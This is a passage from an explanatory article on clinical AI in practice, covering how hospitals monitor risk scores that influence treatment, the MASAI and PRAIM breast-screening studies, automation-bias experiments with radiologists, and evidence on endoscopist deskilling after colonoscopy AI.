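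The observational version lets doctors treat as they see fit and corrects for their choices. For predictive values it uses the inverse weighting described in the previous section, which gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unlikely. Once doctors start using the score, the hospital has to run a preliminary study of how they choose treatment before monitoring can begin. It also has to assume no unmeasured confounding.

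The randomised version assigns the drug at random, with known probabilities that favour the treatment the score recommends. Because these probabilities are known, the weights are exact and don't depend on guesses about why doctors chose a treatment.

The difference in weights can be large. Suppose the drug lowers a patient's predicted risk by 50 percentage points. Under the settings in the paper's appendix, doctors who follow the score closely give such a patient the drug 95% of the time, so each one who goes without it counts as 21 people. Under randomisation, the chance of getting the drug is 73%, and each such patient who goes without it counts as fewer than four. Large weights make the chart erratic, and the weights get larger as doctors trust the score more.

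The overconfidence chart needs no weights. It compares each patient's outcome with the predicted risk under the treatment that patient received. In ordinary care, it still requires doctors to record their reasons, but it does not require a preliminary study.

### Which charts detected the change

In the simulation, risk rose suddenly after the first 500 of 4,000 patients. Feng and colleagues created 12 settings by varying which patients were affected (everyone, a known group making up 40%, or a group of 35% that did not match the groups on the chart), whether the rise occurred with or without the drug, and whether it was 10% or 20%.

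The naive chart was the fastest to raise an alarm when everyone's risk changed, but only partly because of that change. The PPV had already dropped when doctors began acting on the score. In other settings the chart was among the slowest. A hospital therefore could not rely on either the presence or the absence of an alarm.

Among the charts that corrected for treatment, the overconfidence chart consistently detected the change best. Its advantage tended to be greatest when the change was small or affected fewer patients, which is when a hospital most needs help. Neither of the other two criteria was reliably better than the other. Feng and colleagues set the limits for those two in a way that made them more sensitive, which makes the overconfidence chart's advantage more convincing.

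Randomised data helped only in some settings. Most of the simulated patients went without the drug in ordinary care, and randomisation gave it to more of them. Charts using randomised data therefore detected a change in risk with the drug sooner, but took longer to detect a change in risk without it. Randomisation generally made little difference to the overconfidence chart, so Feng and colleagues consider that chart, used with ordinary records, a reasonable choice for this score. They add that the score may need recalibrating first.

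The simulation's assumptions favoured the observational charts. Each patient had only two measurements, doctors never acted on anything outside the records, and the researchers assumed they could estimate doctors' habits with negligible error. In practice, anaesthetists also notice that a patient is anxious or was sick after an earlier operation, and may not write it down.

### Monitoring only the untreated patients

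A companion study, *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022), takes a simpler approach. The hospital could check the score only on untreated patients, since the drug cannot have changed their outcomes. Their average risk is misleading because doctors mostly leave low-risk patients untreated, so the chart compares patients with the same predicted risk. If doctors treat 80 of 100 patients with a predicted risk of 40%, about eight of the remaining 20 should get nausea. If they treat 50, about 20 of the remaining 50 should.

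This works if doctors do not use an unrecorded sign of risk to decide which of those patients to treat. It can also work if they do, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Suppose doctors withhold the drug from patients who seem less prone to nausea, so that only 30% of the untreated group get nausea instead of 40%. If that rate later rises to 45%, the chart still shows a rise of 15 points.

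When doctors rely heavily on the score, the monitoring chart can be slower to detect changes in risk. In one set of simulations, doctors treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%. When the true risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, detection took much longer, because hardly any of them remained untreated. When it changed among both low-risk and high-risk patients, heavy reliance on the score made little difference to detection time.

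The score's deterioration is also harder to detect if doctors change their habits at the same time. In the worst simulated case, the chance of an alarm fell by 30%. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues think this coincidence unlikely, since doctors would have to know exactly when the score had failed. But the nurses at Michigan noticed the surge in sepsis alerts within weeks, so doctors might well start relying on their own judgement at about the time the score deteriorates.

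The study also describes a safer way to retrain the model. The hospital updates it on untreated patients and reserves a separate group of these patients for the chart. After a large simulated change, retraining delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. After a small change, the chart raised an alarm less than half the time, often because retraining had already corrected the model.

The researchers then tried the chart on 2,434 surgical records from UCSF. They trained a nausea model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in mid-December 2019, counting anyone who received at least two anti-nausea drugs as treated. The chart started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm late that year. The anaesthesia department had changed how it gave the drugs, the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery, and COVID-19 had affected many patients' health. The chart could not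 show which of these changes was responsible.

A second model, which the researchers retrained after every ten patients, improved from an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.63, and the chart raised no alarm. Its monitoring began only in October 2020, months after the apparent change, so it can't be compared fairly with the fixed model. The doctors had never seen either model's predictions, so the records could be used to test whether the chart detects a real change, but not whether it works when the score influences treatment.

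### Hiding scores, randomising drugs or correcting the figures

Hiding the score for some patients gives the cleanest check on how well it predicts nausea under the care doctors would give without it. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) describes a trial in Utrecht that randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated more than 12,000 patients over two years, either to see the predicted risks or to work as usual. In the usual-care group, the researchers could measure the model's accuracy without the score influencing treatment. After they adapted the model to local patients, its AUROC was 0.68.

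Doctors who saw the score gave more preventive drugs, but their patients had no less nausea, so patients whose doctors did not see it had lost nothing measurable. The hospital later added a treatment recommendation to the score, and nausea then decreased, although that study compared periods before and after the change and had no randomised control group. Once a score works, hiding it withholds the benefit from some patients. Ansari and colleagues object that these patients may face extra risk or get less than their fair share of care, especially after doctors have come to depend on the score.

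The Utrecht trial also shows why tracking nausea rates cannot replace checking how well the score predicts nausea. The rate did not improve, even though the score predicted about as well as similar scores.

Hiding scores from a small share of patients limits the harm but yields little data. If the hospital in the first example hid one score in ten, only ten of every 1,000 patients would have a hidden flag. About four of those ten would get nausea if the score still worked and two if their real risk had halved, so the hospital would need several thousand patients to tell the difference with any confidence.

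Randomising the drug instead measures the risk with and without treatment, but it harms patients more directly. Among 1,000 patients whose risk of nausea the drug would cut by 50 percentage points, the simulation's randomised version would leave about 270 untreated, compared with about 50 in ordinary care. This would cause roughly 110 extra cases of nausea. Patients might agree to this for a short, unpleasant side effect that doctors can treat if it occurs. But withholding antibiotics from patients with suspected sepsis just to check a sepsis score would be indefensible.

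Modelling doctors' choices withholds nothing from anyone, but it rests on assumptions the hospital cannot fully test. Ansari and colleagues propose a related correction that adds back the cases the score has prevented:

true PPV = observed PPV + (cases prevented per patient) / (share of patients flagged).

In the first example, the extra treatment prevented 20 cases among 1,000 patients, or 2%, and the score flagged 10% of patients. The corrected PPV is 20% + 2%/10% = 40%, which is the true value. If the hospital wrongly believed that the drug prevented 15 cases per 100 patients treated instead of 20, it would calculate a PPV of 35%.

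This gives the size of any decline, whereas the CUSUM charts show only that something has changed. It also tolerates some kinds of error. For example, in an intensive care unit that is always full, a score can change which patients get a bed but not how many, so a constant error in the estimated benefit almost cancels out. So far the correction has succeeded only in simulations. It suits scores that make one yes-or-no prediction per patient and affect care only through alerts, which rules out the Epic sepsis score because it makes a new prediction every 15 minutes.

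### After the alarm, and in real hospitals

An alarm does not show which patients are affected or why. Several of the same researchers have since worked on that problem in *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025). They give the example of a readmission model that is 85% accurate at one hospital and 83% at another. The small difference could conceal a large drop in accuracy for one group of patients.

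Their method, SHIFT, first tests whether any sufficiently large group has suffered an unacceptable loss of accuracy. It does this separately for changes in who the patients are and for changes in how their measurements relate to the outcome. If it finds such a group, it tests which variables could explain the loss, so that staff can repair the model for those patients without changing it for the rest. Because SHIFT keeps every explanation the data cannot rule out, a hospital with few records may end up with a long list of possible causes, and someone who knows the wards still has to find the real one.

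Hospitals do not seem to have adopted causal charts for routine use. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a review that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA have any plan for surveillance after deployment. UCSF's *IMPACC Monitoring* describes a more conventional approach at UCSF's own hospitals. For AI scribes, which draft notes of patients' visits, a panel of clinicians, data scientists and others rated possible measures from 1 to 9. A measure went forward if it scored at least 7 for importance and 5 for feasibility. A chart that requires a model of doctors' habits might score too low on feasibility.

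Zuckerberg San Francisco General Hospital uses a predictive model to find patients with heart failure who need extra care, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Replicating Readmission Reduction Success in the Safety Net* (2025). Hospital slides published by the Lean Enterprise Institute (2024) report that the readmission rate for these patients fell from 33.3% to 20.1% after the programme began. Other changes may have contributed, but if the programme caused the whole drop, a model that had correctly predicted the old rate would now appear to overestimate risk by about two-thirds. Retraining it on the new records could then take the extra care away from the patients who benefited from it.

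## Breast screening: using AI to decide how many radiologists read a scan

Human review depends on clinicians' limited time, and breast screening takes up a lot of it. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish randomised trial, standard screening found cancer in five of every 1,000 women, so radiologists spent almost all their reading time on mammograms (breast X-rays) of healthy women. The trial tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second radiologist.

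### Two radiologists for every mammogram

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists examine every mammogram. They can take a difficult scan to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together whether to recall the woman for more tests. In MASAI's standard group, about three in four recalled women did not have cancer.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, the trial's interim report by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one more cancer for about every 2,300 extra readings, and many countries are short of breast radiologists.

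Two radiologists reading the same scan still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one diagnosed between a clear screening result and the next screening. These cancers generally have a worse prognosis than those found at screening, and in hindsight 20% to 30% of them looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. The interval cancer rate is therefore a better test of a screening method than the number of cancers it finds.

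### How MASAI used the score

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total.

The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scans that scored 8 or more, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were told to read the scan before turning on the marks. They were also supposed to recall any woman whose scan was in the riskiest 1%, unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Radiologists made every decision to recall or clear a woman, and could still ask for a consensus meeting.

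Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score first, though this might seem to invite automation bias, because they wanted to "take advantage of the bias introduced by AI". They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew cancer was unlikely and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was likely.

The interim report covers the first 80,000 women. This is how the scores divided those in the AI group.

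| AI score | Radiologists per scan | Women | Cancers found | Women per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 1 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,000 |
| 8 or 9 | 1 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

Double reading would have required more than 60,000 readings for the women in the first row. The whole AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44% fewer than the 83,231 in the standard group. Lång and colleagues did not time the radiologists, but estimate that at 50 scans an hour this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

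### What the full trial found

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026, *The Lancet*) reports the main results after two years of follow-up. The counts of cancers and false alarms in the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

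| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms (recalled, no cancer) | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers with almost no increase in false alarms. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the difference was not statistically significant.

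The rise in sensitivity is hard to interpret because most of the extra cancers found with AI were not matched by a fall in interval cancers. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it, a difference of 11, which leaves about 65 of the 76 extra cancers to explain. Some of these may be due to chance, since two random groups rarely contain the same number of cancers. The others would have been found at a later screening or would never have harmed the woman. Finding a harmless cancer is overdiagnosis and can lead to unnecessary surgery, but these cases still raise the measured sensitivity. Without the 65 cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would be 77%.

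Hernström and colleagues give some evidence that most of the 76 extra cancers mattered. Fifty-three were invasive, and most of these were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning that they had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase in these was in the lowest grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the standard group. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. Later screening rounds should help show whether the AI is finding dangerous cancers early. If it is, radiologists should find fewer advanced ones in those rounds.

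### What a non-inferiority result establishes

The trial mainly tested whether the interval cancer rate with AI was acceptably close to the rate with double reading. In this kind of trial, called a non-inferiority trial, researchers decide in advance how much worse the new method may be, and the method passes if the data rule out anything worse. In MASAI, the limit was 20% more interval cancers.

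The observed interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. But the data are consistent with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not establish that AI reduces interval cancers or that the two methods are equally good. If the true rate were 18% higher, 100,000 women screened with AI would have about 32 more interval cancers.

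The same results would have failed with a limit of 10%. Lång and colleagues say they chose 20% by weighing interval cancers against reading workload. That is reasonable where radiologists are scarce, but a screening service with plenty of them might not accept the trade-off.

A carelessly run trial can also pass this kind of test, because the two groups will look alike if many patients get the wrong method. That is not a concern here, since only about 400 of the 105,934 women had a different kind of reading from the one assigned.

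The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't separate the effect of the score from that of the marks. It also used one reading centre, one make of mammography machine and one version of the software, and most of its 16 radiologists were very experienced. The software version determines how many scans with cancer are read by only one radiologist. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, found that the version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, while a newer one gave it to 93.5%. Both gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers.

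### A second look after a normal reading

In Germany, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and the PRAIM study kept both readings. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The software came from Vara, where some of the researchers work. It tagged more than half of all scans as normal in the radiologists' worklist and also provided what the researchers call a safety net.

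The safety net appears only after a radiologist has called a scan normal. If the software rates that scan highly suspicious, it displays an alert, marks the suspicious area and prompts the radiologist to reconsider. The radiologist can accept or reject the suggestion, and a consensus conference makes the final decision about recall.

Among 260,739 women in the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough for an alert. Radiologists saw the alert for 2,233 of them and accepted it for 1,077. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or one cancer for every 11 alerts shown. Eisemann and colleagues say that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist might have caught some of them. Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts they saw, and only follow-up over two to three years will show how often they were right.

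The study estimates that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled about the same share of women. But PRAIM was not randomised. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use the AI viewer. Some used it for the scans tagged normal and switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a zoom function they wanted for difficult cases.

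This is confounding, because the AI's tag affected which viewer radiologists used and was also related to whether the woman had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues drew a causal diagram to decide what to adjust for, then gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. Before adjustment, radiologists recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. After adjustment, the figures were 37.4 and 38.3. Several checks supported the adjusted results, but those results still depend on the method of adjustment, unlike MASAI's.

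In situ cancers accounted for about 60% of the extra cancers detected in PRAIM (one per 1,000 women), a larger share than in MASAI. Overdiagnosis is therefore a greater concern in PRAIM.

The "normal" tags may also have made radiologists less careful. In the AI group, where at least one radiologist used the AI viewer, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged normal, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the other group, where neither did, they found 25 among 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers of cancers are small, though, and the scans in the two groups may have differed.

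### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Averages from large studies are a poor measure of how radiologists behave when the AI is wrong, because most scans are normal and the software usually gets them right. Experiments can include enough AI errors to measure how radiologists respond to them.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with the help of what the radiologists believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, it suggested a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a scan looks. The researchers had chosen these suggestions themselves. The first ten were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often radiologists chose the correct category.

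| Experience | Radiologists | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) reports that wrong AI suggestions often misled even the very experienced radiologists, who had practised for more than 15 years on average.

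The gap exaggerates the harm from wrong suggestions because the radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so it also includes the help they got from correct ones. Choosing the wrong category also may not change whether the woman is recalled, so it does not necessarily mean missing a cancer.

A newer experiment included readings without AI. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten readers from Britain's NHS, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with a commercial AI product. The researchers chose the set to include 14 cancers the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these cancers (ten of the 14) without AI and 39% (between five and six) with it. Eye tracking showed that readers fixed their gaze slightly less often on the scans with these cancers when they had AI.

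By contrast, readers raised fewer false alarms with AI than without it on 14 scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, so specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Low suspicion scores shown with the marks may have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal scan on which the AI placed three marks, two with a suspicion score of 35% and one with 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it unaided, but only two did with AI.

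AI guidance can also usefully narrow a radiologist's search. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 eye-tracking study, radiologists with AI looked longer at suspicious areas and less at the rest of the breast, and their accuracy improved. The study's 12 radiologists read 150 mammograms, and their AUROC was 4% higher with AI (Hall, 2025, *Mammography Study*). This narrower search is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but radiologists may miss a cancer that is somewhere else.

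False AI findings mislead readers in some settings. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) on brain scans. When the AI reported an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated the scan as normal in seven of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers rated it as normal in 19 of 30 readings with or without AI.

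### Whether explanations protect the reviewer

If reviewers could see why an algorithm reached its answer, they might notice when the answer is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

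Each participant saw two cases without AI, three with an ordinary model's predictions and three with those of a deliberately biased model. The researchers randomly chose about half of the participants to also see explanations, which were images showing the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the model. Accuracy without AI was 73.0%.

| Model | Change in accuracy, no explanation | Change in accuracy, with explanation |
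|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, explanations improved accuracy by 2.3 points (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). A modest benefit therefore can't be ruled out, but even a gain of 7.2 points would not have undone the harm. Some of the explanations should have been easy to see through. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* says they openly highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80.

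An image of this kind shows which areas influenced the model's answer but not why. Pesapane warns in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that such an image can make a wrong answer more convincing, and advises radiologists to treat it as a prompt to look again. Jabbour and colleagues tested only image-based explanations, so a written reason that a doctor could check against the patient's record might work better.

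### Why the trials went well despite the bias

The automation bias seen in laboratory studies is compatible with improved screening in Sweden. In an invented example, the AI flags 80 of 100 cancers.

| | Cancers the AI flags (80) | Cancers the AI misses (20) | All cancers (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found without AI | 60 | 14 | 74 |
| Found with AI | 72 | 8 | 80 |

Among the cancers the AI misses, the radiologists' sensitivity drops from 70% to 40%, similar to the drop in Taib and colleagues' experiment. Overall sensitivity still rises from 74% to 80%, close to the figures in MASAI, because the AI flags far more cancers than it misses. At these rates, the benefit disappears once the AI misses a third of all cancers. It missed slightly more than that in Taib and colleagues' test set, 14 of 40 cancers, because the researchers had favoured cases the AI got wrong.

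The share of patients with cancer also affects how radiologists read mammograms. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024) had three radiologists read 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, using double reading with consensus discussions. Half of the mammograms came from women with cancer.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
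|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

The researchers think the study radiologists gradually realised that cancer was common in the set and became quicker to suspect it. The AI had been calibrated for ordinary screening and had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96% on its own, so using it moved the radiologists' results back towards those figures. This made them miss more cancers in the experiment, but the same effect might have helped the original radiologists find more in ordinary screening, where they found only 61% of cancers.

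MASAI was designed to use this effect. The scans for double reading were in a separate worklist, where radiologists found cancer in one woman in 14, so they had good reason to look carefully. In the single-reading list, they found cancer in about one woman in 1,000.

The information on the screen probably matters too. In Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the system displayed the answer that the radiologist had to give, which made it easy to copy. MASAI's radiologists saw a score and some marked areas, and had to decide about recall themselves. They recalled only 38.9% of the scans in the highest-risk 1%, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms, so they did not simply follow the score. Copying can also be prevented by hiding the AI's result from radiologists, as in the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes.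 The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that replacing one of two radiologists with AI in that study found at least about as many cancers as double reading.

The order of reading may be a third reason. Radiologists in MASAI read each scan before turning on the marks, and those in PRAIM saw an alert only after they had called a scan normal. A radiologist who has already formed an opinion can compare it with the AI's. Pesapane calls this the cheapest protection available. It was incomplete in both studies, because MASAI's radiologists saw the score before reading and PRAIM's saw the "normal" tags. Neither study compared different orders. According to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers and colleagues are now running experiments that compare showing AI results immediately with showing them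 only on request.

Radiologists' habits may also change with time. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found with AI rose from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned to use the software and come to trust it more. More trust helps when the software is right, but Lång and colleagues warn that it could turn into over-reliance. Radiologists might also lose some of their skill, a risk that the next section examines in colonoscopy.

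A hospital that adopts this kind of screening therefore needs to monitor the cancers that the software scored low. If a new scanner or software update caused the AI to miss more cancers, radiologists who relied on it would miss more too, and scans on the single-reading list have no second radiologist to catch the error. Many of those cancers would be found only as interval cancers, up to two years later.

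## Colonoscopy: whether doctors lose skill when AI assists them

Deskilling occurs when doctors who regularly work with AI get worse at the same task without it. It develops more slowly than the error a radiologist makes by following a wrong suggestion on one scan. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, of colonoscopy. In this procedure, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube and removes growths that might turn into cancer.

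### Boxes on a live video

The software analyses the video while the doctor slowly withdraws the camera, and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp. The doctor decides whether it is a polyp and whether to remove it. A laboratory then checks whether a removed polyp is an adenoma, the kind that can become cancerous. The software can mark only what the camera shows, so it doesn't help if the doctor fails to look behind a fold in the bowel wall.

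Hospitals can't count the adenomas a doctor misses, so they track the adenoma detection rate, the share of the doctor's examinations that find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later or die of it.

Randomised trials show that AI raises this rate while it is on. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* combined 48 trials with 38,986 patients. The three systems with the most reliable evidence increased detection by 15% to 26%, which would raise a rate of 30% to between 35% and 38%. But much of the gain comes from tiny adenomas, and no randomised trial has yet shown fewer cancers or deaths, according to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a September 2026 review.

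### The fall in Poland

Four Polish centres introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial. The equipment automatically switched the AI on or off according to the date of the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations from about three months before the AI arrived with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. They excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the AI arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 28 years' experience.

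The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The rate fell at every centre, but by very different amounts.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | Afterwards, with AI off | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
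| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |
| All | 226 of 795 (28.4%) | 145 of 648 (22.4%) | −6.0 |

Rates fell most at the centres where they had started highest. Budzyń and colleagues suggest this may be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high figure to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why Centre 3 fell more than Centre 2, but it does not explain the overall fall well unless the researchers chose the centres for their high rates.

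Doctors found the same number of advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per examination before and after AI was introduced. They found cancer in six patients before and eight afterwards. These numbers are too small to show that the missed adenomas were harmless, but there is no sign that doctors began overlooking the most dangerous growths.

### What else changed that winter

Doctors did not choose when to use the AI, which removes one common source of confounding. But the study still compares two periods, and other things changed between them.

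More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, but the later patients were also slightly younger. Doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for age, sex and the reason for the examination barely changed the result. However, the reason was unknown for more than a third of patients, so the adjustment could have missed a change in why people had the examination.

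The doctors' workload may well have risen after the AI arrived. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The study counted 795 examinations before the AI arrived and 1,382 afterwards, including those with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, points out that tiredness or hurry might also lead doctors to find fewer adenomas. However, the study counted only diagnostic examinations, which partly replaced screening ones, so the doctors' total workload probably rose by less than these counts did.

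The examinations with AI offer a rough check on whether lost skill explains the fall, because the same doctors performed them in the same months. If doctors had only become worse at working without AI, their detection rate with it should have been at least the earlier 28.4%, and probably higher, since the same product, ENDO-AID, raised detection by about a quarter in trials. The actual rate with AI was 25.3%. The difference from the earlier rate was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, or doctors may have become less careful even with the AI on. But a change in patients or workload would lower the rates both with and without AI, and seems likely to account for part of the fall.

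Budzyń and colleagues read the same figures differently, suggesting that AI looks good in many trials partly because doctors who use it on some patients do worse than usual on the others, who form the comparison group. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) gives some evidence against this as a general explanation. It compared 42 randomly selected American veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI devices with 97 that did not. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% where doctors had the devices and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% where they did not. Doctors in the second group had no devices to become dependent on, so deskilling could not have lowered their rate.

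Budzyń and Romańczyk, two of the Polish researchers, said that a fall of this size at several centres "points to a genuine change in behavior", The Hospitalist reported. In a later reply to letters in the journal, they and their colleague Yuichi Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and ask for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on the study that comes closest so far to a replication. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, a measure that doesn't require a laboratory result.

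| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced (over 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced (100 to 1,000) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither group showed a significant gain or loss after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two, so the study makes a lasting loss less likely but cannot rule out one nearly as large as the Polish fall. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret because an average of 17 months separated their first and last phases, and ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss.

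The two studies also differed in whether doctors were still using AI. In Poland, they worked without it on some days and with it on others, while in Norway they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. That would fit Osmani's doubt that someone with nearly three decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, but a habit could change that fast. In an eye-tracking experiment that both research teams cite, endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. A doctor used to waiting for the software to draw a box may search less actively on a day when none will appear.

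At a Japanese hospital that put AI in half its endoscopy rooms for three years, doctors' adenoma detection without AI did not decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), Okumura, Kudo and colleagues report that doctors with high detection rates at the start improved even in the rooms without AI, while those with low rates stayed about the same. However, doctors could have improved through ordinary experience over three years, and the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomes the result, notes that the research team included developers of the software.

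The patients in the two sets of rooms also differed somewhat. In matched groups of equal size, doctors found 31 invasive cancers without AI and 16 with it. *Reply to Henry and East* argues that these tumours, about 2 cm across on average, were too large for AI to make much difference to detection, so the gap probably reflects unmeasured differences between patients.

A short-term drop in attention is plausible given these studies, but they do not prove a lasting loss of skill. Neither the Norwegian nor the Japanese study can rule out a modest loss.

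### Why a loss of skill would be hard to see

Even a modest loss of skill matters if the doctor is the safeguard against the software's mistakes. In an invented example, 100 adenomas appear on camera. The software normally marks 90 of them, and the doctor removes all of those. A doctor who has lost no skill also finds 60% of the unmarked ones, while a deskilled doctor finds 30%. The table shows how many adenomas each doctor removes, before and after a faulty update that makes the software mark only 60.

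| | Software marks 90 | Software marks 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill undiminished | 96 | 84 |
| Deskilled | 93 | 72 |

The loss of skill causes the doctor to miss three extra adenomas when the software works well and 12 when it doesn't. The number would be higher still if a cyberattack or computer fault left the doctor with no software.

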